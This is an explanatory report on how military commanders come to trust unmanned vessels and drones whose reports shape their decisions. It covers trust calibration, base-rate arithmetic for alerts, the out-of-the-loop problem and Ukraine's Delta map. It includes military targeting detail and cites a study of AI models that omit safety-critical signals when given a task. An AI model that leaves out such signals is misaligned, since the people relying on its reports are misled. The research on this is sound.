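# How commanders and operators trust unmanned platforms that shape decisions indirectly

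## What indirect influence is, and the terms needed to discuss it

Unmanned platforms are aircraft, vessels and ground vehicles with no person aboard. A human may steer one remotely, or it may run for hours on its own software. Armed forces use them to watch, carry supplies, clear mines and attack. They also affect the decisions of people who don't operate them. This influence is indirect when it reaches the decision-maker through a shared picture of the situation, another person or a changed set of options. For example, a commander, the person who makes a decision and answers for it, may act differently because of a symbol on a screen, a remark from a colleague who works with the platform, or the fact that an uncrewed vessel is close enough to send.

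An invented example helps to keep these apart. A naval commander aboard a frigate is responsible for a busy strait. Three unmanned vessels patrol it, one at the northern entrance, one in the middle and one in the south. Their operators, the people who control or supervise them, work ashore. Objects that the vessels' cameras and radars detect appear as symbols on a shared display in the frigate's operations room, among symbols from many other sources. One evening a small open boat leaves the fishing grounds and heads towards a tanker without transmitting any identification. The middle vessel has it on camera, and a symbol labelled "suspect" appears on the display. The commander must decide whether to stop the boat. The tanker's crew may die if the boat carries explosives and nobody stops it, but the people aboard may be fishermen, who could die if a boarding goes wrong.

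### Three routes to one decision

An unmanned platform influences the commander most obviously through the symbols on the display. The commander has not seen the boat and reasons from the category that software or a person gave to a grainy shape on camera. A lack of symbols also influences decisions. When none appear at the northern entrance, the commander takes it to be clear and keeps the helicopter in the south. Michael Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, a study of trust in military AI, argues that this kind of influence is easy to miss. The algorithms that merge sensor data can sit so deep in a system that users do not notice them, even though they shape what users understand and therefore what they decide.

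People can also influence the commander's decision. The commander calls ashore to the operator, who has watched the boat for twenty minutes and thinks the crew are handling nets. Then the frigate's own watch officer, who has worked with these vessels for a year, remarks that the software labels half the fishing fleet "suspect" at dusk. Neither remark is on the display. The commander is now relying on a person's judgement of a machine, which is only as good as that person's experience of it. Mayer describes a proposal by the scholars Heather Roff and David Danks to arrange this deliberately by giving each unit a "liaison officer" who knows an autonomous system well and whose judgement of it could guide the others.

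The remaining way the vessels influence the decision is by changing the commander's options. Without them, the commander could send a boarding team, fire a warning shot or let the boat go. With them, the commander can also put the middle vessel between the boat and the tanker, since it would have no sailors aboard if the boat blew up. Waiting becomes easier too, because a camera will keep the boat in view. But the vessels can also add pressure to act. A commander may feel bound to do something about a distant boat that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and the unmanned vessel is one more thing to protect. The vessels would change the decision even if every symbol on the display were correct, so better sensors alone cannot eliminate this influence.

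A single boat can have all three effects at once, but they need different checks. The commander can compare a doubtful symbol with the video behind it, and can ask a colleague exactly what they saw. To check the effect on the options, the commander can only ask whether they would choose the same course if the boat had a crew, which is harder to answer.

The operators ashore interact with the vessels directly. They steer or supervise them, notice when salt clouds a lens, and learn each vessel's quirks through experience. *Human–Robot Interaction* (Goodrich and Schultz, 2007) surveys the roles that arise when people and robots work together. Its chapter *Problem Domains in HRI* starts from an existing list (supervisor, operator, mechanic, peer, bystander) and adds, among others, the "information consumer", who does not control the robot but uses information from it, for instance in reconnaissance.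 This role describes a commander looking at the display. It does not quite cover a commander whose options widen because a vessel happens to be near, since that person need not use any information from it. Whether an interaction is direct depends on what someone is doing at the time, whatever their rank. If the commander takes over the camera controls, the interaction is direct for as long as that lasts.

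### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. An agent can be a machine or a human being, so the commander can trust the middle vessel and its operator in the same sense. Vulnerability means that the person stands to lose something if the agent fails. Trust is not at issue when the outcome is certain or nobody would mind a failure.

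Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a platform's report, or on the absence of one. The commander relies on the vessels when sending a boarding team because a symbol appears, and also when leaving the northern entrance unguarded because no symbol appears there. Lee and See connect trust to reliance using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, the commander believes the vessels' software has labelled most boats correctly this month, so trusts it, intends to act on its next report, and does so unless prevented.

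Other researchers place trust at a different point in the sequence. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined it in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which makes it an intention. *Trust Us*, a conference paper that compares this definition with Lee and See's, connects the two through risk. In its account, people weigh their attitude against the risk they perceive, and this determines their willingness to be vulnerable. The account suits military decisions well, because the same degree of trust in a vessel may be enough for sending a second camera but far too little for opening fire.

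Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Suppose the middle vessel has an excellent record and the commander would gladly send it to inspect the boat, but it is twenty minutes away and the boat will reach the tanker in five. The commander trusts the vessel but sends the helicopter instead. Lee and See mention this kind of case, in which operators trust a machine and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it. Now suppose that fog keeps the helicopter on deck, the frigate's radar cannot distinguish a small wooden hull from the waves, and the commander thinks poorly of the vessel's software. The commander acts on the vessel's report anyway, because there is no other information. Mayer notes that in some situations people may have no second sensor to check a machine's information against. A log of how often a commander followed the vessels' reports is therefore a poor measure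 of how far the commander trusted them.

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the platform is in the conditions at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds this reliability overtrust and trust that falls short of it distrust, and they give a civilian example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. The corresponding errors of behaviour are automation bias, relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice although it is known to be at least as good as the alternative.

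The definition includes the words "in the conditions at hand" because a machine's reliability can change with conditions. Suppose the vessel's software labels 95 boats in 100 correctly in calm daylight and 55 in 100 at dusk in a swell, and that half of all sightings fall in each condition. A commander who expects it to be right three times in four is correct on average, but trusts it too little in calm daylight and too much at dusk. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust follows such differences in capability, and "functional specificity" for how far it separates one function of a machine from another. A commander in the strait needs both, because a vessel that is very good at spotting boats may still be very bad at judging their purpose.

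Trust is harder to calibrate for someone who doesn't work with the vessel directly. An operator sees its mistakes as they happen, while the commander hears about only the few that somebody mentions. Lee and See's diagram of how trust develops includes reputation and gossip among the influences on trust. For a commander who has never handled the vessels, these may be the main influences.

### What the commander knows and what the display supplies

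Situational awareness means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley published this three-level model in 1995. In the strait, the commander perceives a small boat, its position and its speed. The commander then understands that the boat has left the fishing grounds, sends no identification and is closing on a tanker, and projects that it will be alongside in ten minutes.

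A display can supply interpretations and forecasts as well as observations. If it shows a plain dot with a speed beside it, the commander must work out what the dot means. The label "suspect" is an interpretation, and a dotted line from the boat to the tanker is a forecast. On the screen, they all look like something the camera picked up. The camera may be excellent and the interpretation weak, but a commander who does not know where observation ends and interpretation begins cannot trust the camera more than the interpretation.

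The shared display is the common operational picture (COP), on which a command combines reports from many sources. Definitions differ on whether all users see the same thing. Sõnaveeb's *COP* entry, from an Estonian military term bank, gives two in English: "a single identical display" for more than one command, and a picture "tailored to the user's requirements" from common data. Under the first definition, the commander and the operators ashore are looking at the same thing. Under the second, their displays can differ and still both be the common operational picture. The commander may have hidden the fishing fleet to clear the screen, while the operator assumes that anyone can see the suspect boat came out of a group of thirty others just like it.

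### Remote control, autonomy and whom one trusts

Under remote control, a human steers the platform and works its sensors over a link. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes the other extreme, autonomous drones, as systems that can navigate, make decisions on board and carry out complex operations without human control. Many platforms fall between the two. Mayer treats automation and autonomy as a continuum, from predictable tasks that humans fix in advance to a machine that chooses its own course of action, and observes that people tend to regard an autonomous function as mere automation once they are used to it. A single vessel can also have functions with different degrees of autonomy. The middle vessel in the strait might steer itself around shipping and propose a label for each boat, while the operator confirms the label and handles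 all radio communication.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapon systems defines them as systems that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). An unarmed vessel that patrols by itself for a month doesn't meet this definition, however much it affects somebody else's decision to fire. The wording is under revision because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. CSIS, a Washington think tank, would treat a kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system itself, which is closer to the commander's situation. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions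 Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing terms instead, but also finds that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely conflate the categories around it.

A platform's degree of autonomy affects whom the commander is trusting. Trusting a remotely controlled vessel largely means trusting its crew ashore to be awake, competent and candid about what they cannot make out. The camera and the link matter too, but a good operator will notice when they fail. As software takes over, trust depends less on the crew and more on how the machine behaves. It also depends on the machine's makers, who decided which boats it was trained on and what makes a boat suspect. Mayer describes how a person can trust automation because they trust its designer's intent. He adds that an autonomous system exercises something like judgement, so trusting it requires some understanding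 of its purposes and how it reaches its results, as well as a record of good performance.

The commander also relies on the organisation that fielded the vessels. It tested them, decided how many each operator supervises and set the rule for when a human must confirm a label. The commander can inspect very little of this work and mostly has to assume it was done. Which of these parties failed affects how much the commander can still trust the vessels. If a tired operator confirmed a wrong label, the other two vessels are as reliable as before, but a fault in software that all three run puts every symbol from them in doubt.

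### Why the matter is pressing in 2026

Far more people now work from machine-assembled pictures than did a year ago. Palantir's Maven Smart System merges data streams and intelligence for US commanders and speeds up targeting. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and the Coast Guard is pursuing it too (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). Steckler cites an intelligence official's estimate that computer vision raised the number of targets the system could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding the language model Claude raised it to 5,000. Spread over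 24 hours, that is one every seventeen seconds, which is too fast for any commander to check the data behind each symbol.

Unmanned platforms have multiplied, mostly remotely controlled ones. Russia and Ukraine both make millions of unmanned systems a year, and Steckler finds that the vast majority of those in use there are far from autonomous. Most small drones flown through a video feed are only as effective as their pilots. In that war, trusting a drone's report still means trusting a person whom the commander may never have met. The pilot may also be working from poor images, because some units have lowered the resolution of the images their drones send back to escape enemy detection.

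The invented strait has a real counterpart in the Strait of Hormuz, where both sides have used unmanned vessels in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. US sea drones have hunted mines, and Barrett (2026) reported in *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* that they also attacked a naval maintenance facility. On 29 November US forces struck an Iranian unmanned vessel that they suspected of laying mines, according to Newsweek's *Iran's Emerging Drone Navy Could Cost the US Dearly* (2026).

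An incident in September resembled the commander's problem even more closely. The US military watches shipping in the region with Saildrones, which are about eight metres long and can operate by themselves. Toropin (2026), in *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats*, reported that US forces had destroyed two boats whose crews, according to the US command, were trying to seize a Saildrone. A day earlier, Iranian state media had reported that a pair of fishing boats had been attacked off Iran's southern coast and that several fishermen were missing. If both accounts describe the same event, they disagree about what the boats were, which is what the symbol in the strait is supposed to show. The decision about whether to attack would not have arisen without the unmanned vessel, because there would have been nothing to seize.

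## How an unmanned sensor's reports become the commander's picture

The small open boat in the strait reaches the commander as a symbol labelled "suspect" in seven steps. A camera records light, software detects an object in the image, software or a person classifies it, a link transmits the report, more software fuses it with reports from elsewhere, a screen displays the result, and the commander interprets it. Information is lost along the way, and several steps add something the camera didn't record.

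### From the water to the screen

A camera three metres above the water has a horizon about six kilometres away, so the middle vessel can cover only a small part of a long strait. Zooming in narrows the view further. A 30-degree lens takes in a twelfth of the horizon, and while the camera follows the suspect boat, it records nothing behind the camera. According to Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, autonomous ships need a wider and more redundant set of sensors than traditional ships, including night cameras, laser ranging and sound detectors. Bad conditions still leave gaps. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a study for the London think tank RUSI, reports that strong wind shortens drone flights. The Ukrainian units in the study usually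 attack around thermal crossover, when a target and its background are about equally warm and thermal cameras lose contrast.

Detection software scores patches of the image and reports those that pass a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more boats but also mistakes more waves for boats. Ukraine's armed forces combine their battlefield reports in a system called Delta. James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American mission supporting Ukraine, describes it in Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works* (2026). Avengers, the AI that scans drone video for Delta, identifies 70% of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the footage it processes, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, and takes about 2.2 seconds for each. The 70% excludes anything the camera could not show, such as a gun under a net. Andreasen gives no rate of false alarms, and without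 one nobody can work out how reliable an alert is.

Classification usually discards the detector's score. A boat scored as a 55% match for an attack craft and one scored at 95% can both be labelled "suspect". The label also adds a judgement about the crew's intent, which no camera can record. Delta's users preserve some of the uncertainty. A human reviews each cue and, as Andreasen describes it, identifies the object only as precisely as the evidence allows, with "unknown" as an option.

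Transmission takes time. A boat doing 30 knots covers more than 900 metres a minute, so a three-minute-old report places it almost three kilometres from its actual position. Jamming lengthens the delay or cuts the link. Patrikarakos (2023) was in a Ukrainian command post during a drone attack when two of the screens went black and a message appeared about the livestream resuming. Everyone in the room could see that the video had stopped, which would not be clear from a symbol that stayed on the map after its feed was lost. People also lose detail when they pass reports on by hand. In the US Army, Andreasen writes, a drone crew may report a position by voice or chat and send a screenshot to a staff section, and soldiers may then retype the target into two or three separate systems.

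Fusion software has to match reports to objects. Suppose the vessel's camera places the boat at one point and the frigate's radar shows something 400 metres away. The software either treats these reports as one boat or displays two. It may label a fishing boat as an attacker if it merges two boats whose paths crossed, and the commander sees two suspects if it splits one boat in two.

The display then reduces what is left to a position, a shape and a colour, and the commander often gets even that through somebody else. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in a US Army Research Laboratory paper on command systems, observe that commanders depend heavily on their staff to process and analyse information. As a tentative label passes between people, they can come to treat it as fact. The software's output might be "small boat, 62% match". The operator ashore confirms "suspect", the frigate's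 log records "suspect vessel closing on tanker", and the officer who takes over the next watch hears about "the attack boat", although no new information has arrived since the software's output.

Reports of damage are similarly open to interpretation. According to Watling, Ukrainian analysts assess that drone strikes have destroyed only about half as many Russian artillery pieces as public claims suggest. The videos showed hits, which people interpreted as destruction, but many of the guns were only damaged, and the Russians later recovered and repaired them.

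### What an alert is worth

Suppose that the vessel's detector flags 90% of hostile boats and 5% of harmless ones, and that 2% of the boats in the strait are hostile. Out of a thousand boats, it would correctly flag 18 of the 20 hostile ones and wrongly flag 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Only about 27% of its alerts would therefore be for hostile boats.

| Of 1,000 boats | Alert | No alert | Total |
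|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 boats that set off an alert are hostile, or about 27%. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, makes the same calculation with proportions:

P(hostile | alert) = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.27

The alert makes the boat about thirteen times as likely to be hostile, but at 27% it is still probably harmless. Harmless boats are so common that the 5% of them that trigger alerts outnumber the 90% of hostile boats that do. Whether 27% is enough to act on depends on how much harm would come from acting against a harmless boat or ignoring a hostile one.

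The probability that a flagged boat is hostile depends heavily on the conditions. The watch officer said the software labels half the fishing fleet "suspect" at dusk, which is a false-alarm rate of 50%. If the detector still catches 90% of hostile boats at that hour, an alert raises the probability that a boat is hostile only from 2% to about 3.5%. At noon an alert raises it to 27%, but the symbol looks the same. The watch officer's remark therefore helps the commander more than a slightly better camera would.

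### Counting the same evidence twice

The effect of a second alert is easiest to calculate using odds. Before any alert, the odds that the boat is hostile are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. An alert is 18 times as likely from a hostile boat as from a harmless one (90% divided by 5%), so it raises the odds to 18 to 49, the same 27% as before. A second, independent alert multiplies the odds by 18 again, making them 324 to 49, or about 87%.

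This is correct only if the two alerts err independently, meaning that a harmless boat that triggers the first is no more likely than any other harmless boat to trigger the second. Suppose the vessel's software flags the boat, and ten minutes later an intelligence cell ashore reports a suspicious boat at the same place. The commander now has reports from two organisations. But if the cell ran the same software on the same video, its report was certain to agree with the first and adds no evidence. The probability is still 27%, but a commander who treats the reports as independent believes it is 87%.

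Most real cases fall in between. Suppose a human analyst reviews the video the software has flagged and accepts 95% of the correct alerts but also 60% of the false ones, because the same grainy shapes mislead both the analyst and the software. The analyst's agreement multiplies the odds by about 1.6 (95% divided by 60%) and brings the probability to 37%. Separate cameras don't guarantee independence either. If all three vessels run the same software and it mistakes stacked fishing gear for weapons, it can make the same mistake from three angles.

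A second source helps when it can reveal something that the first could not. Ukrainska Pravda's *Fighting in the Matrix* (2025) describes how staff in a drone regiment's command post spotted a Russian tank in black-and-white night video. A neighbouring unit's feed showed the tank's gun glowing white with heat, a sign that it had fired recently. On the frigate, the commander would have to ask where each report came from to know whether there were two pieces of evidence or one.

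### What silence is worth

In the table, 933 of 1,000 boats set off no alert, and two of those are hostile. If the vessels' cameras cover the whole strait, the absence of an alert therefore lowers the probability that a given boat is hostile from 2% to about 0.2%, which is strong reassurance.

Now suppose that the cameras cover only half the strait and that boats of both kinds are spread evenly across it. Ten of the 20 hostile boats are out of view, and the detector misses one of the ten in view, so 11 hostile boats cause no alert. Of the 980 harmless boats, the 490 out of view cause no alert, and neither do 95% of the 490 in view, which makes about 955 in all. The probability that a boat is hostile if it causes no alert falls only from 2% to about 1.1%.

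That 1.1% is an average of two very different figures. A boat that passed a camera without an alert has a 0.2% chance of being hostile, while one that no camera covered has the same 2% chance as before. A commander who knows which half of the strait the cameras covered can send the helicopter to the other half. Without that knowledge, the commander has to apply 1.1% everywhere, which is too high for the covered half and too low for the rest. Commanders therefore need to know where a platform did not look as well as what it found, but an ordinary map of symbols does not distinguish water where the platform looked and reported nothing from water where it did not look.

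Coverage also changes with time. If a patrolling vessel has any given stretch of water in view for five minutes in every twenty, it covers a quarter of the strait at a time, even if its track on the chart looks complete by the end of the day. Ukraine has begun to record some information about coverage. Next Gen Defense describes Mission Control, a part of Delta where drone crews enter their routes and tasks so that commanders can follow all the crews at once. The routes don't show where a drone's camera pointed or whether the picture was any good.

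Silence is even less informative when the enemy knows where the cameras are. If 80% of hostile boats choose the uncovered half, a lack of alerts only lowers the probability from 2% to 1.7%. Soldiers in Ukraine evade surveillance on land too. Watling reports that Russian troops infiltrate in groups of two to five behind thermal sheeting that they hold away from their bodies, and that larger groups follow when the weather is bad and Ukrainian reconnaissance is weak. In 2025, Jacoby visited a command centre near Sloviansk where five men were watching feeds from about three dozen drones. The feeds showed no fighters, weapons or military vehicles because both armies had learned to hide them, but the Russians could still have advanced at any moment.

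An officer of Ukraine's 1st Separate Assault Regiment gives a different impression in RBC-Ukraine's *No mission worth senseless loss of lives* (2026). According to the article's summary of the interview, drones make movement impossible to conceal. The accounts may describe different sectors and weather. But someone who learns about the enemy mainly from drone video will rarely hear of movements the drones missed, so such confidence is weak evidence that they missed none.

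Software may also fail to report a hazard because of the task it was set. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) examines models that, when given a particular task, leave out safety-critical signals they would otherwise report. It predicts that people who trust a high-scoring system too much will not question such omissions. If the vessels' software searches only for small fast boats, the absence of a report about a drifting mine is not evidence that the water is clear.

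### Delta and the shared map in Ukraine

Delta grew out of a problem with slow reports. In 2014 a volunteer group called Aerorosvidka was experimenting with reconnaissance drones to help Ukrainian artillery in the east. Target positions were passed along a chain of radio calls, and the target was often gone before the guns could fire. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a New York Times report from command posts on the eastern front, recounts how the group made a shared digital map instead. The army largely resisted it until the invasion of 2022. In August 2025 the defence minister announced a decree to introduce Delta at all levels of the armed forces (Rozouvan, *Ukraine's Delta system to become ‘only source for data transfers' across AFU*).

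The reporters watched the whole process in one underground command post. Software drew coloured frames on live drone video, green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces and orange where the two were hard to tell apart. A red frame appeared around a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates, which put a diamond on a map that every nearby unit could see. Within minutes, three attack drones were in the air. The first missed, and the officer then sent the position and footage of the miss to two other units, whose drone pilots could try next.

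This map gives commanders information they once had to ask for or never learned. They can watch other units' video. Andreasen describes an operator with thirty feeds on one screen, chosen by unit and area from a larger pool. Commanders can also open the record behind a symbol, which may hold an image, the time, the source and the name or handle of whoever reported it. One officer showed Méheut and Konovalova the history of a Russian howitzer, including its first sighting, the number of attacks on it and the units that made them. In another case, the software revealed a hidden artillery crew by combining scattered sightings that meant little separately. A battalion chief of staff said the time from reporting an enemy position to the first artillery round had fallen from at least 20 minutes to three to five.

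These accounts come from people who use Delta, and Andreasen wants the US Army to buy it. They are good evidence that reports now travel faster and further, but they include no count of how many symbols on the map are wrong, so they can't show whether commanders' beliefs have also become more accurate. Delta's single record for each object should reduce double counting, since several crews can add to one entry instead of filing separate reports. But it could make double counting worse if five people confirm a label after watching the same video and a sixth reads their names as five sightings.

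The map also depends on what people enter. Nine Ukrainian commanders, from company to brigade level, told The Kyiv Independent about systematic false reporting between the ranks. Even good software distributes a false report as quickly as a true one. An accurate picture also doesn't guarantee that anyone can act on it. In Modern War Institute's *Data Defeat*, US Army major Wayne Culbreth writes that the defenders of Pokrovsk in late 2025 could see Russian troops infiltrating the city block by block but lacked the infantry, and the capacity to direct them, to respond in time.

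### Out of the loop

Someone who receives a finished assessment has less to go on when it turns out to be wrong than someone who worked it out from raw reports and remembers the reasons, including the doubtful ones. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. When automation does a task well, the person supervising it loses track of the situation and then copes badly if the automation fails. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris demonstrated this in 1995 by automating a navigation task with an expert system, software that recommends decisions, and then making the system fail. Participants with lower situational awareness took longer to decide after the failure. The researchers attributed the loss of awareness mostly to participants passively receiving information instead of actively processing it.

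The commander in the strait has never steered the vessels, so "out of the loop" means something slightly different on the frigate. *Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes a control loop, in which a person can act on the system, from an information loop, which keeps the person aware of the situation, and reads Endsley and Kiris as writing mainly about the information loop. A commander can fall out of the information loop even while sitting in front of the display all evening.

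Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted automation as greater if it did more of a given stage or reached a later one. They ranked the conditions within each experiment, then used Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1, to test whether results rose or fell with the degree of automation.

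| What the experiments measured | Studies | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved routine results and made people worse at taking over. The evidence that it reduced awareness is weaker than the average suggests, since five of the 11 studies found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. The figures also measure how consistently the results moved in one direction, not the size of the effect. In the clearest case, Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robotic arm in routine and abnormal conditions. The highest level of automation went with the best routine performance, the lowest workload and the poorest awareness.

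The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also helped to choose an action. Tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for taking over after a failure. The second figure appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, so it is tentative. If it holds, the commander is better placed to take over after a failure when the display offers only labels than when it also recommends an action such as "intercept".

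Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and the few experts came from fields such as flying or air traffic control. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. A frigate's operations room has things the laboratories lacked, including colleagues who may notice what the commander has missed.

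More recent studies have found the problem in new settings, but its size remains unclear. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes programmers who review code written by AI agents, lose familiarity with it and struggle to fix even simple faults. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of autonomous ships and found that unsafe actions by remote operators are concentrated in emergencies and handovers, when someone who has been watching must suddenly take part. Vasta and Biondi (2025) point out in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that studies of partly automated cars still give conflicting results on how the automation affects drivers' mental workload.

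Part of the difficulty is measuring how well operators follow events. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) examines a situation closer to that of the operators ashore. Its 18 participants monitored hazards involving ground and aerial vehicles, with information on a screen, through touch or both, and then rated their own awareness and workload. Such ratings measure how well people feel they are following events, so someone who never noticed a hazard has no reason to rate their awareness low.

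### Commanders drawn into the detail

Live video can also draw a commander too far into one part of the loop. Roger McDermott, a specialist in Russian military thought, argues in Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield* (2026) that live video creates an "illusion of control". A brigade commander can now watch events that only a company or platoon commander would once have seen, and can send instructions almost at once. But the picture leaves out a great deal. A blue icon shows where a company is, but not whether its leader has slept in the past two days or whether the soldiers trust their new replacements.

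Culbreth describes the same temptation from the company commander's position. A brigade headquarters may have 150 staff to interpret the video, while the commander, working in a basement, may have one tablet and a few people who are already busy with supplies and casualties. If the brigade can send orders straight to that tablet, its officers may start directing individual squads, and every message is one more thing for the commander to read during a fight.

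Both arguments rest on experience and military doctrine, and neither author measured how often this happens. There is firmer evidence that drone video makes very detailed control possible. Watling found that Russian command posts follow infiltrating soldiers by drone and guide them by radio to their hiding places. Complaints about interference by senior commanders are also common in Ukraine. *Micromanagement by General Staff and Commander-in-Chief Syrskyi is hindering effective command* (Kyrylenko and Romanenko, 2025) cites military sources who said it was slowing critical decisions. *Why Ukraine's military shake-up is really a fight over how to win* (Meduza, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov made a similar charge against Syrskyi after leaving office. Neither report blames drone video, and commanders can also interfere by telephone.

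Shared video can also let senior commanders interfere less. Andreasen found that Ukrainian forces delegate much of the authority to attack to the lowest level able to use it. Higher headquarters can watch and redirect the effort, but reports no longer have to pass through them. How much senior commanders interfere seems to depend on who may decide what, and whether everyone knew this before the video appeared.

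The frigate's commander could take over the middle vessel's camera and study the suspect boat for ten minutes, which might settle whether its crew are handling nets. But the commander also decides where the helicopter goes, and would spend those ten minutes watching one boat through a lens that covers a twelfth of the horizon, while the display still showed nothing at the northern entrance.

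## How trust forms and when it matches a platform's reliability

The commander in the strait doesn't know the vessels' error rates at every hour and in every sea, so can't calculate how far to rely on each alert, and the boat will reach the tanker in ten minutes. Lee and See argue that trust guides people when a machine is too complex to understand fully and no procedure covers the situation. It can guide them badly. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, points out that people often confuse a machine's trustworthiness, which testers can measure, with a person's trust in it. Trust is calibrated only when it matches the machine's trustworthiness.

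### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divide the grounds for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does, including its past record. For the middle vessel, this is the share of boats it has labelled correctly. Process is how the machine works and whether that method suits the situation. The vessel's software might compare each boat's speed and heading with those of the fishing fleet. Purpose is why the designers built the machine and whether its present use fits what they intended. They may have built the software to catch smugglers, not to guard a tanker.

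People infer one basis for trust from another. After a month of correct labels, for example, a commander may assume that the method behind them is sound. But if the vessel's software picks out small boats by their wakes and the month was calm, the record won't show that the labels could become unreliable in a swell. Anyone who knows about the wakes would trust the vessel less as soon as a swell got up, while someone relying on the record alone would have no reason to until the software made mistakes.

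According to Lee and See, trust tends to be volatile when it has only one basis and steadier when it has several. They cite Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 study of workers adapting to new technology, whose trust began with trial and error, then came from understanding how the technology operated, and finally became something like faith. A commander who has never handled the vessels may have to start with faith in the navy that issued them. That can be reasonable, since people trust engineers they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the job, but the commander still won't know how reliable the vessels are at dusk or in a swell.

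*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) recounts that the US military deployed SWORD, a ground robot meant to support combat operations, in Iraq in 2007. The robot was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. Someone who has seen a robot move for no apparent reason has grounds to doubt its other behavior too.

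### Disposition, situation and learning

Performance, process and purpose describe the machine, but two people with the same information about it can trust it differently, and one person's trust can change from day to day. In 2015 Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed 101 papers on trust in automation, covering 127 studies, and sorted the sources of this variation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the difficulty of the task, the risk, and how busy or confident the person is. Learned trust comes from experience, both before and while using a particular machine. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, Pak (2017) considered Hoff and Bashir's account the most detailed on how the field in which people use a machine might affect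 trust, and noted that earlier studies had not compared fields within a single experiment.

People who are inclined to trust automation can still be good at noticing its failures. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See hypothesise that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do. A navy would therefore not necessarily catch more errors by picking only sceptics to supervise its drones.

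Tiredness is a situational factor that may affect trust. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a 2021 US Army report by Wilson, Long and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 22 drone operators flew an hour-long simulated mission with software that pointed out possible armoured vehicles. The software was 90% accurate for half of the operators and 70% accurate for the other half. Operators trusted the more accurate version more, and the difference in trust was about twelve times as large among the most tired as among the least tired. Most of them had come to the laboratory after a working day of over twelve hours. But splitting 22 people by accuracy and by three levels of fatigue leaves about four in each group, so a larger study would need to confirm the pattern.

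### Which factors matter most

Hancock and colleagues tried to measure how strongly each influence affects trust. They found 29 studies of trust in robots published between 1996 and 2010, of which ten reported usable correlations and eleven reported usable experimental comparisons. They treated a correlation of 0.10 as small, 0.25 as medium and 0.40 as large.

| Factor | Average correlation with trust |
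|---|---|
| All factors together | 0.26 |
| The robot's performance (reliability, false alarms, failures) | 0.34 |
| All characteristics of the robot | 0.24 |
| The environment (teamwork, type of task) | 0.11 |
| The human (ability, personality) | 0.09 |

Across the experiments, the factors researchers manipulated shifted trust by an average of 0.71 standard deviations, a medium-to-large effect. Performance had the strongest correlation with trust, but at 0.34 it accounts for only about 12% of the variation (0.34 squared). Other causes or measurement error account for the rest.

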